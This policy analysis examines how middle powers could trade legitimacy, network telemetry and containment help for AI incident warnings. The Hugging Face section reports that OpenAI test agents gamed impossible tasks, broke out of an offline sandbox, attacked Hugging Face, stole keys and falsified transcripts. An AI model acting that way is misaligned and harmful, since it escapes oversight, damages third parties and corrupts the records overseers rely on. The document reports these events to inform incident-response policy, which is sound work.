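Tran starts from the fact that nobody, including the developer, can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, so governments and buyers rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules to decide what to trust. The United States and China can't reliably check each other's claims, and each distrusts the other's certificates. A third country that both consider competent can gain influence by vouching for a system or translating between the two sets of rules.

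The study has three cases. South Korea delays and hedges. It makes most of the world's memory chips, and more than half of its chip exports in 2024 went to China. After Washington restricted chip exports in 2022 and 2023, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep sending American equipment to their Chinese factories. Singapore works with the United States, China and the EU issue by issue, and relies on its data centres, undersea cables and certification schemes to stay useful to all of them. India tries to shift the discussion, as it did at the 2023 G20 summit, where it moved the AI debate towards development and inclusion.

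These cases offer only modest encouragement to officials who want warnings. Korea's leverage came from chips, which most countries don't make, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was hinting that it might revoke the waivers. India came closest to relying on legitimacy alone, and it obtained only wording. None of the three countries, including Singapore, obtained information that Washington or Beijing wanted to withhold. Tran doesn't claim to have proved that the strategies caused the results, and acknowledges that three cases are a selective sample.

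Vouching is more promising. Suppose a Chinese developer wants to sell to Malaysian hospitals, whose managers have read about AI agents escaping from tests. A certificate from Singapore's testers would help it more than one from Beijing. Singapore could issue the certificate on condition that the developer reports incidents within 72 hours, and withdraw it if the developer hides one. A country can still bargain with a certificate after granting it, unlike with a vote or a signature.

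### Four institutions

A country could try to attach a request for warnings to its membership of any of these bodies.

| Body | Who is in it | Does incident information pass through it? | What a member could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the EU; the US but not China | Not as part of its published work | Test results, staff time, knowledge of local languages |
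| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | No | Support for continuing it |
| WAICO | 38 countries by August 2026; China but not the US | Not yet, though one account mentions responding to attacks | Ratification, adoption of its standards |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by June 2026, led by the US | No | Its signature, and cooperation on supply chains |

The first is the former International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since dropped the word "safety" from its name. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and finished their first joint guidance on how to test models. The United States has remained a member through the renaming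 and a change of president, so Washington evidently finds the technical work useful.

The network would work poorly as an emergency line because its members are testers who aren't on duty at night. It is better suited to sharing the full account that follows an incident, since its staff would understand the account and already know each other. Its members could also agree on how to grade incidents. But a member's threat to leave would put little pressure on the United States, and leaving would cost the member its access to the people most able to help it.

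The UN Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI forum to seat every UN member alongside companies and researchers. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who talked about adoption and growth. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

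The Dialogue consists of two days of speeches a year, so it can't deliver warnings itself. It could at most endorse a list of national contact points, and many governments would use their influence for something else. The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put building capacity first; most of the others put safety first. An official from a country with few engineers may reasonably prefer training and computers to warnings that nobody at home could act on.

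WAICO is newer and less settled. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July. Vietnam, Brunei, Iran, Togo and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). A summary by RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, gives WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, none of which involves incidents. But *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, which relays a research institute's view, adds joint work on "cross-border AI attack response". If WAICO takes this on, it will come closer to handling incidents than the other three.

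Early members are well placed to find out. The organisation presumably still has to write its working rules, and a government that has signed a treaty usually has to ratify it at home. Indonesia could say that its parliament will ask what the organisation does for Indonesians, and could propose a duty desk in Shanghai to pass on protective notices about Chinese models. It could also ask Beijing to exempt these notices from China's rules against reporting unpublished flaws to foreigners. Beijing would find it hard to refuse the desk in public, since the organisation's stated aims include making AI safe.

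Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its June summit, including the EU, Germany, Chile and Panama. It doesn't currently cover AI incidents, but Washington wants countries to join it, which isn't true of the UN Dialogue. In August, ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that American officials were drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they couldn't belong to both the American and Chinese camps. A government about to receive that letter has bargaining power with Washington, at least until it replies.

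### The leaders' statement and the Paris Declaration

On 21 September 2026, before the UN General Assembly's annual debate, 22 leaders and ministers published a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It refers to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" and asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release. It also asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and asks UN members to consider a new international institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

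The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- Northern and western Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland (its president and its prime minister), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- Elsewhere: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

Neither the United States nor China signed, and the United Kingdom, France and Japan did not sign at first. The phrase about reporting does not specify who reports, to whom or how fast. Its main use is that Australian diplomats can quote it in meetings.

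It also shows how easily governments give legitimacy away. The leaders welcomed "recently launched initiatives" on AI risk without asking for anything in exchange. Some had their own reasons to sign. The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) reports that Albanese is using Australia's work on AI risks in its campaign for a seat on the UN Security Council in 2029 and 2030. If supporting AI safety gains him votes, Washington and Beijing don't need to offer him anything in return.

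Seven weeks later, a smaller group went further. Nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They also recognised the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, incidents where developers lose control of an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. The developers promised to be able to shut down their models during training and internal use as well as after release, which would cover a model like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

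Companies that hold the information signed this text, so it matters more to a duty officer than the September statement does. The wording is still soft, since the signatories agreed only that it would be worth exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Google, Meta, the Chinese developers and Australia are not among the signatories. Signing let OpenAI stand beside heads of government a few months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the host had prepared a list of duty desks, it could have asked each company to register with them before the photograph.

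### What happened after Chernobyl

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the best precedent for turning lost reputation into a duty to warn. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced an accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms had gone off at a Swedish power station that morning. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the convention on 26 September, and it came into force on 27 October.

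Several things helped the treaty move unusually fast. The leaders of the big Western economies, meeting in Tokyo in early May, called for a convention on reporting. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international warning system in a television address on 14 May, so the Soviet Union already supported the idea despite having the most to be embarrassed about. Negotiators could also draw on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1985. Government experts took only about four weeks that summer to agree drafts of this convention and a second one on assistance.

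A government's main duty is to notify other states at once if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect their safety. It can notify them directly or through the IAEA. It must give the nature, time and exact location of the accident, then promptly supply any information that could help others limit the damage. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

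The convention's duty to notify covers accidents at any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those on warships, but not accidents with nuclear weapons. States may report those voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, said they intended to. A similar split might suit AI, with a duty to report for commercial developers and a political promise for armed forces, though the promise would probably produce few warnings.

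States have rarely, if ever, formally used the convention. Japan kept the IAEA informed after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but it is debatable whether its messages counted as formal notices. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its plants had released it, and no government gave notice. States that wanted to stay silent could argue that the release was too small to matter for safety abroad.

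The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires governments to maintain round-the-clock contact points, which the IAEA tests in exercises. This network has been useful even though governments seldom invoke the treaty. Non-frontier states could copy it without waiting the years it would take to agree on what counts as a serious AI incident.

The comparison is weakest on whether an incident would be discovered without a warning. Moscow could not have kept Chernobyl secret for long, because anyone downwind with a Geiger counter could detect the radiation. This means q in the inequality was close to 1, so the nuclear powers gave up little by accepting a duty to notify. A model that quietly copies files from a foreign server gives off nothing that other countries can measure from a distance. Its developer's government would give up more by accepting such a duty, and so would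 have less reason to accept it.

The timing is more encouraging. Governments agreed to the convention while the Soviet Union still wanted to repair its reputation. A government may want to do the same after the next serious AI incident, perhaps for only a few months. Officials who want a convention should draft the text now so that it is ready in time, as the IAEA experts' draft happened to be.

### Hosting a crisis line

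A country can also offer a place to talk. Chatham House has suggested Switzerland, Singapore or the United Kingdom as host of an informal channel, and there are good precedents for this. The first direct line between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. After American forces killed General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Washington sent Tehran a message through the Swiss embassy asking it not to escalate.

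A host such as Switzerland can staff a desk around the clock, keep the lists of names and encryption keys up to date, and confirm that a message is real. It would also treat Washington and Beijing as equal users of the same service, giving China recognition that it wants and would not get from an American-run system.

The three candidates have different strengths:

- Switzerland has the longest record of carrying messages between enemies, and Geneva hosted the first US-China talks on AI in 2024. It isn't a member of the network of testing institutes.
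- Singapore belongs to that network, signed the September statement and has close relations with both powers. It is also a plausible place for Southeast Asian countries to send their own warnings.
- The United Kingdom probably has the best testers of the three, so its staff could tell quickly whether a report about a model made sense. Beijing is unlikely to accept it as neutral, because it shares intelligence with the United States.

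A host doesn't automatically learn what the messages say. If they are encrypted, Singapore knows only that somebody sent an urgent one at 3am. That is a little useful, since it could put its CERT on alert, but if it did so every time, both users would soon notice. It should instead ask explicitly for information, such as a copy of every protective notice that passes through, with permission to forward it to other countries at risk. The sender would give up little by agreeing.

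A host also cannot make anyone answer a call. Beijing did not respond to the Americans during the 2023 balloon incident, and it would not have responded to a Swiss operator either. A host is more likely to help with small technical warnings that do not need to reach a president.

### Washington, Beijing and the value of being liked

The day after the 22 leaders published their statement, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (AAP News, *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*). Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) also quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins." It reports that Albanese, who was in the audience for Trump's speech, had called for a US-China pact modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

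The current US administration is unlikely to give much in exchange for UN approval. If Australia offered to praise American leadership in Geneva in return for warnings of AI incidents, the offer would probably get little attention from senior officials.

But Trump agreed to the incident channel with China within days of that speech, so he can accept warnings under a deal between two governments. He objected to many countries controlling AI together. A request for notices about faulty servers involves no such control, and the country should propose it to Washington as a bilateral arrangement without the word "governance" in it. If the country has approval to offer, it should offer it through Pax Silica, where the administration is recruiting.

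Beijing seems to care much more about broad support. Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to People's Daily Online's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. The Chinese government has staked some prestige on the organisation's success, so a threat by a dozen members to call it useless would worry Beijing.

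Caring about reputation doesn't necessarily make a government more willing to warn, however. A warning is embarrassing too. Let r be the weight a state puts on its reputation, g the credit it gets for warning, s the embarrassment of admitting the incident, and e the embarrassment if others discover that it hid one. The effect of reputation on its choice is then roughly

r × (g + q × e − s)

With made-up values of 2 for g, 10 for s and 30 for e, the bracket is −5 if the chance of discovery, q, is 10%. A state that cares twice as much about its image is then twice as reluctant to warn. If q is 50%, the bracket is +7, and concern for image pushes the state towards warning. The bracket changes sign at a q of about 27%. Incidents inside Chinese developers are hard for outsiders to discover, so q may often be below 27% for Beijing, and concern for its image would then discourage it from warning.

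An official can change the bracket even if she can't change q. A protective notice that names nobody might cut s from 10 to 3, which would make the total +2 at a 10% chance of discovery. She can also raise g by giving credit, though this conflicts with confidentiality because people can't credit a warning they never hear about. She could get around this by publishing a yearly count. Vietnam, for example, could announce that China had warned it four times without giving any details.

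Non-frontier states should give credit only after they receive a warning. In January 2020 the World Health Organization publicly praised China's openness about the new coronavirus, partly in the hope of getting more information. Recordings obtained by the Associated Press later showed WHO officials complaining in private that China was sharing too little. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before the authorities released it. Beijing already had the praise, so it did not need to release the genome to earn it.

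Kazakhstan may be the first country to face the choice in full. It is a founding member of WAICO, it joined Pax Silica in June, and its president signed the September statement. If Washington sends its letter, both powers will want Kazakhstan's answer. Once Kazakhstan has answered, the power it chose will have no further reason to make concessions. It would do better to ask both powers to register their developers with the Kazakh CERT before it answers, and then to renew its membership a year at a time, if the rules allow that.

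## Offering network data that helps detect incidents

Network data keeps its bargaining value better than support for WAICO or Pax Silica, which is worth most before a country gives it. New records arrive every day, and the country can stop sending them if the warnings stop. Telemetry, meaning the records that networks and computers keep of their own activity, is also useful at home even if no foreign government wants it.

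### What a country's networks can show

An AI system acting outside its developer's control uses the same internet as everybody else, so it leaves much the same traces as a human hacker. A government can collect several kinds:

- Traffic records list which machine connected to which, when, and how much data moved. They leave out the content, but they can show that a tax office server sent 40 gigabytes abroad on a Sunday night.
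- Domain lookups are the requests that computers make to turn a website's name into a numerical address. Some governments run a lookup service for their own agencies, which logs the requests and blocks known malicious names.
- Alerts from national CERTs combine reports from many organisations, and somebody has usually judged that they matter.
- Decoy servers look like real systems but have no real users, so almost any visitor is lost or hostile. Defenders also leave fake passwords and keys where a thief would look, and wait for someone to use them.
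- Abuse reports are complaints to a hosting company about the machines it rents out. They help when an intruder has taken over somebody's rented machine, because the company knows whose it is.

None of these records directly identifies an AI system. Encryption hides most of the content. Investigators have to infer that an AI was involved from the speed and pattern of the activity, and they will rarely be able to tell which model it was.

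The records also don't cover what happens inside a developer's systems. A foreign CERT can't tell from them that a model has deceived its testers, or that an employee has copied model weights onto a disk. It can't detect agents preparing to break out until they connect to something outside.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent tries to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

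Many of the agents had tasks that happened to be impossible and looked for ways to cheat, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI for six days. It found that about 1,200 agents had contacted each other through a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

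METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so the account of who noticed what comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report, and Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | From which records | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | An alert about scanning inside its research network | The hacking test had caused it; staff let the test continue |
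| 5 July | OpenAI | An alert after the shared internal service crashed | Agents had taken over the service; staff took it offline, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Security alerts that an AI system had sorted and linked | An AI-driven intruder, owner unknown |
| 19 July | OpenAI | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | An intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, with no known link to Hugging Face |
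| 20 July | Both | Stolen keys that both companies had found, and the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's records | It was one incident |

The first two alerts were the best chances to prevent the attack, and only OpenAI could see them. OpenAI concedes in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand on 5 July that the agents had been communicating. Foreign network data would not have changed that.

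Hugging Face could have reacted faster too. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT company, explains that several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody put them together in time. The agents did most of their work over the weekend. Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day.

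OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this a day earlier, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the intruder had stolen them.

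In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. That is accurate for the intrusion into its own systems, but OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face by comparing records with that company. By then Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, and iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said the FBI knew before OpenAI noticed anything.

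### Would anyone else's data have helped?

Data from outside OpenAI clearly did help, both by identifying the culprit and by providing a check on OpenAI's own records, which were not fully reliable. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale, and that its data missed some of their activity. Logs on somebody else's server would be harder for an agent to rewrite, particularly after it lost access to that server.

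Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's account of how it reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions by matching its own logs with logs the agents had left on a rented machine they used as a base. According to noze, traffic records also showed that the agents had not copied Hugging Face's internal database in bulk. OpenAI could hardly have established that by itself.

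However, all of this came from the victim and from machines that the agents had used. A government watching traffic in a third country would have learned much less. The agents sent their commands and stolen data through ordinary public websites with good reputations, so their domain lookups would have looked normal. They also disguised the data they took, and a simple search of even Hugging Face's own logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

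A decoy key might have worked better. The agents relied heavily on passwords and keys that people had carelessly left online. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face keys in a public dataset, checked that they worked, and shared them with the others. If one of the 14 had been a decoy, its owner would have received an alert the day before the break-in. The alert would not have identified OpenAI, though, because the agents generally connected through other people's machines.

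A CERT could also have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's notice and the discovery of OpenAI's role. The notice listed no accounts or machine names that a developer could look up. If a CERT had sent those details privately to the few companies that run agents in very large numbers, and asked each to check whether its own agents had used them, OpenAI might have discovered its role on 16 July.

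The same kind of question could have exposed the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found only when it reviewed billions of past runs. If Services Australia had noticed one odd request before dawn on 19 June and sent OpenAI its time and source address, OpenAI could have searched a few minutes of activity instead. But Australia would have had to notice the request and keep its logs. OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach, so an agency that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had nothing left to check. A 2021 White House memo told US federal agencies to keep most security logs easily accessible for 12 months and in storage for another 18.

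Network data can also point to the wrong culprit. Schneier, a security expert, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For a week, Hugging Face knew it had a skilled attacker but did not know who was behind the attack. A government in that position would do well to ask the developers before accusing anyone.

### Paying with data, and making silence riskier

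By the earlier inequality, a frontier state warns if b + h + q(E + L) is larger than C. Network data can raise the payment b, the help h and the discovery probability q.

Data that a country gives the frontier state in exchange for warnings adds to the left-hand side. Regular reports from decoy servers add to b, because American agencies can use them against criminals and spies as well as runaway AI agents. Logs from a specific break-in add to h, because they show the developer what its model did.

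Data that a country keeps and uses at home raises q. Suppose an incident touches n foreign networks. A fraction w of all networks have someone watching them, and a watched network notices the incident with probability d. Each affected network then detects it with probability w × d, and the chance that at least one of them does is

q = 1 − (1 − w × d)ⁿ

Suppose an incident touches 10 networks, and each watched network has a 25% chance of detecting it. If 20% of networks are watched, each of the 10 has a 5% chance of detecting the incident. The chance that all 10 miss it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so q, the chance that at least one detects it, is about 40%. If 60% are watched, each has a 15% chance, the chance that all 10 miss it is about 20%, and q is about 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show that partial coverage can be very valuable, since the frontier state can't know in advance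 which network will detect an incident.

The formula assumes that the networks are independent, meaning that one network missing the incident does not change the chance that another will. But many organisations buy the same security product, and an agent that gets past it once will get past it wherever it is used. In the extreme case, either all the watched networks notice the incident or none does, and q cannot exceed 25% however many networks are watched.

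| Share of networks watched | 10 networks, independent | 4 networks, independent | 10 networks that notice together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 19% | 22% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% | 25% |
| 100% | 94% | 68% | 25% |

The middle column fits the Australian incidents of June 2026 better, because OpenAI's agents reached the systems of four organizations there. The last column suggests spending on variety before coverage. A country whose hospitals all use one monitoring company might gain more from a few unusual decoys than from signing up another fifty hospitals.

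Independence also fails in other ways. The organisations that watch their networks tend to be the best run, while agents get in most easily where nobody is watching, so the real q is probably lower than the formula suggests. Alerts can also look independent when they all have one source. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), published on 21 July, relayed Hugging Face's own disclosure, which is useful but is not a second detection. Sharing can still help if an alert from one network prompts the operators of others to look harder. Chatham House recommends that middle powers strengthen their existing network on AI risks so that it can share information about threats.

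Discovering an AI incident also requires tracing the intrusion to a developer, which Hugging Face could not do alone. If outsiders succeed half the time, the 40% falls to 20% and the 80% to 40%.

Suppose the loss from being found out, E + L, is 100 and the cost of warning, C, is 60, in arbitrary units, with no payment or help. With full tracing, the state stays silent when 20% of networks are watched, because its expected loss from silence is 40, which is less than 60. It warns when 60% are watched. If outsiders trace only half the incidents, it stays silent in both cases. But if the country with 60% coverage also offers data worth 25 in exchange for a warning, the expected loss and the data together come to 65, so the state warns. An official may therefore need to use her data both to help detect incidents and to reward warnings.

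### Britain's radar and the American satellite catalogue

Allies of the United States have long supplied it with data and received warnings in return. On 15 February 1960 Britain and the United States agreed to build a missile-warning radar at Fylingdales, in Yorkshire, and it went into service in 1963. The United States supplied the radar equipment, Britain provided the site, and the Royal Air Force ran the station, which sent its data to both countries. The radar would have given Britain about four minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack and the United States considerably more.

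Britain had a radar site that Washington could not get elsewhere, because a radar has to be where it can detect the missiles. Britain still had that advantage 40 years later, when the United States had to ask for permission to upgrade Fylingdales for its missile defences. London agreed in February 2003.

The British also didn't have to wait for an American official to decide to tell them, because their own officers were reading the screens. By contrast, the United States ran a similar radar at Thule, in Greenland, with its own personnel. A country that offers telemetry should ask for the British arrangement, with its own analysts in the room where American analysts combine everybody's data.

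The American agreements on space tracking are closer to what most countries could hope for. The US military keeps the most complete public catalogue of satellites and debris. On 10 February 2009 an American communications satellite collided with a dead Russian one, and the military soon began checking far more satellites for likely collisions. That October Congress passed a law allowing the Defense Department to exchange tracking data with foreign governments and companies. By April 2019 the department had 100 agreements, 20 of them with national governments, including Japan's and Romania's.

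Some of the terms would suit AI incidents. The military warns satellite operators of a dangerous approach even if they have no agreement, but operators with an agreement can get more detailed data. Recipients must not pass the data on without permission. The law protects the United States from lawsuits over the information it provides or receives, which removes one of the main deterrents to warning. A similar law could protect an AI developer that sends a protective notice to a foreign CERT.

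Australia offered a useful location as well as its signature. American sensors covered little of the southern sky, so in November 2012 the two countries agreed to move a US radar from Antigua to Western Australia, where it was working by 2017. Many countries on the list have no such advantage but get warnings anyway, because debris from any collision endangers American satellites too. AI incidents don't always threaten American interests in this way, since the United States loses little directly if an American model damages a server in Thailand.

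### How Sweden found out about Chernobyl

Sweden detected a Soviet nuclear accident in 1986 with its own sensors and without an agreement. Early on 28 April, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear power station set off a radiation alarm with his shoes. The plant's managers thought they had a leak and sent most of the staff away. But radiation was also high elsewhere in Sweden, and the radioactive particles had come from a reactor, not a bomb. The winds of the previous days suggested that they had come from the Soviet Union.

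Swedish diplomats asked about it in Moscow, and Soviet officials denied knowing of any accident. By some accounts they changed their minds after the Swedes said they were about to alert the International Atomic Energy Agency. Soviet television announced the accident at about nine that evening.

Sweden could force the announcement because it had many separate measuring stations, some of which it had set up to detect nuclear weapons tests. It could also work out where the radiation came from, and it was prepared to go public. Tracing an AI incident to its source is much harder. Radioactive particles carry evidence of their origin, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached it through rented machines and ordinary websites, and fully tracing them required the developer's own records.

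So the data will usually be most useful for asking developers questions. If an official asks OpenAI, "Something used these accounts on our servers between 4am and 5am. Was it yours?", the company has to choose between admitting the incident and lying to a government. Lying is riskier than saying nothing, so L is much larger than if nobody had asked. Developers could agree in advance to answer such questions within, say, 48 hours.

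### Does Washington need any of this?

American companies run much of the world's cloud computing, and American intelligence agencies collect a great deal of foreign traffic. If Kenya offered the United States a copy of its domain lookups, the United States might already have them. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, and Americans held the relevant evidence throughout.

That evidence still took a week to come together because it was held by separate organisations that were not sharing it with each other. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) describes the US government's dealings with Anthropic in June as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along. She wants a centre where the government and AI companies would exchange information about threats. She is concerned with people misusing AI rather than agents escaping, but such a centre could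 also take reports from foreign CERTs.

The objection is strong for bulk traffic records and weaker for data from inside organisations. Washington has no easy lawful way to read the logs of a Kenyan ministry's web server, and only the ministry's staff know which requests are normal there. A non-frontier state should offer small amounts of this internal data, with a note from someone who has looked at it.

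China probably has more to gain, because its developers can't monitor the copies of their open-weight models that other people run. If Indonesia's CERT noticed copies of a Chinese model attacking servers autonomously, its records would help the developer find a fault it had no other way to detect. Indonesia could offer such records in return for warnings about the models that Chinese companies run themselves.

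### Privacy

Telemetry contains a lot of personal information. The EU's highest court ruled in October 2016 that even a website visitor's changing internet address can be personal data, and European law restricts sending personal data abroad. The law accepts network security as a legitimate reason for a CERT to process such data, but that does not settle where the CERT may send it. An EU decision of July 2023 allows transfers to American companies that join a privacy scheme, but government agencies can't join. Sending data to China is harder still. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data.

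A CERT can avoid most of this by sending only facts about the intruder. The address of the attacking machine, the time and the form of the malicious request are usually enough. Better still, the developer can send the CERT a list to search for. If OpenAI gives Germany a list of accounts that its agents misused, German staff can look for them in German logs and report only the matches.

If neither side wants to show its list, both can run their entries through the same one-way function and compare the resulting strings. The function turns a key or password into a string that nobody can practically turn back. Hugging Face and OpenAI could have matched their stolen keys this way without either revealing a key. This works for long random keys but not for traditional internet addresses, because there are only about four billion of them and a laptop can try them all.

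### Showing your own weak spots

A log that shows how an agent got into a system also reveals the flaw it used. If Services Australia had sent its full server records to an American agency, it would have revealed what software it ran and how long an intruder had gone unnoticed. Some of the agencies that would receive such records also spy on other countries, and leaked records could reach criminals. Countries should therefore repair a flaw before they share anything that reveals it, even if this delays sharing by a day or two.

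Decoy servers avoid both problems because they have no real users whose privacy needs protecting, and their records reveal little about the country's real systems or defences. They are also cheap enough for a small country to run. But agents will find a decoy only if it resembles something they are looking for. The agents in July were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, and the one in June was researching medical spending, so a decoy that imitated a bank might have caught neither.

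Sharing too much also weakens Washington's reason to warn Australia. If Washington receives everything that Australia's sensors record, it can check whether they caught a particular incident. If they did not, it knows that Australia is unlikely to find out, so q for that incident falls almost to zero and Washington can safely stay silent. An Australian official can avoid this by answering questions about specific incidents instead of handing over a complete feed, and by not revealing which networks her government watches. She might tell Washington that Australia runs decoys, but not how many or where.

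## Offering help with containment

When network data reveals an AI system running where it shouldn't be, someone has to contain the incident, which means stopping it from spreading by shutting down, blocking, isolating or repairing the affected systems. An American developer can switch off its own computers, and Washington can give orders to American companies. But if the system has reached a hospital server in Jakarta, only the hospital or the Indonesian government can lawfully shut that server down. A country can therefore offer to act quickly within its borders on machines that the frontier state has no right to touch.

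### What the host government can order

Much of the containment in the host state, where the affected machines are, needs no official order. A hosting company can suspend a customer who breaks its terms of service, often within minutes, and a bank can temporarily hold a suspicious payment. The government is needed when an owner refuses, doesn't answer, or fears a lawsuit for cutting somebody off.

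| Order | What it stops | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Seize or switch off servers | The copy running on them | Switching off wipes the working memory, which may hold evidence |
| Suspend cloud accounts and domains | Machines the agent has rented, and web addresses it uses to send and receive instructions | A host controls its own national domain, such as .id, but an American company runs .com |
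| Freeze payments | The renting of more machines | Cryptocurrency held outside an exchange is out of reach |
| Isolate a hospital or part of a power network | Spread through connected systems | Patients or customers lose services |
| Force urgent repairs | A second break-in through the same flaw | Owners need staff, and a fix that works |

Police used several of these powers together in January 2021 against Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals rented out. Two of its three main servers were in the Netherlands, so the operation depended on the Dutch. Stolen payments can get through when the host country acts slowly. In February 2016 hackers moved $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank to accounts at a bank branch in Manila. Requests to stop the payments arrived on a public holiday in the Philippines, and the branch paid out most of the money the next day.

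Some governments have much stronger powers to intervene than others. Under Australia's critical infrastructure law, which covers many data centres, ministers can direct an operator to act during a serious cyber incident and, as a last resort, send in the Australian Signals Directorate. A country without such a law should pass one before offering help with containment, because otherwise nobody would have the authority to give the orders it promises.

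### American data centres on foreign soil

The offer becomes more valuable as American developers move their computers abroad. The biggest such project is in Abu Dhabi, where G42, an Emirati AI company, is building a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, according to Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*. The cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, and G42 told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East (*From Oil to AI*) that it was discussing the other four gigawatts with American cloud companies.

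Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, projects in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) that the first 200 megawatts will be running in December 2026 and the full gigawatt around January 2028. The first phase would have the computing power of about 253,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI's latest satellite picture dates from November 2025, so the opening may well be delayed.

OpenAI also announced projects in Norway and the United Kingdom in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic both plan large sites in Australia. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have run cloud data centres in countries such as Ireland, Japan and Singapore for years. Data centres of all kinds use about a fifth of Ireland's electricity.

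Any host state can send police into a data center on its territory, disconnect it from the grid or the internet, and give orders to its staff. It can't read encrypted disks, alter the model or stop copies running in other countries. In Abu Dhabi the formal powers may hardly matter, because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan could probably have the power cut with a phone call. He controls G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*.

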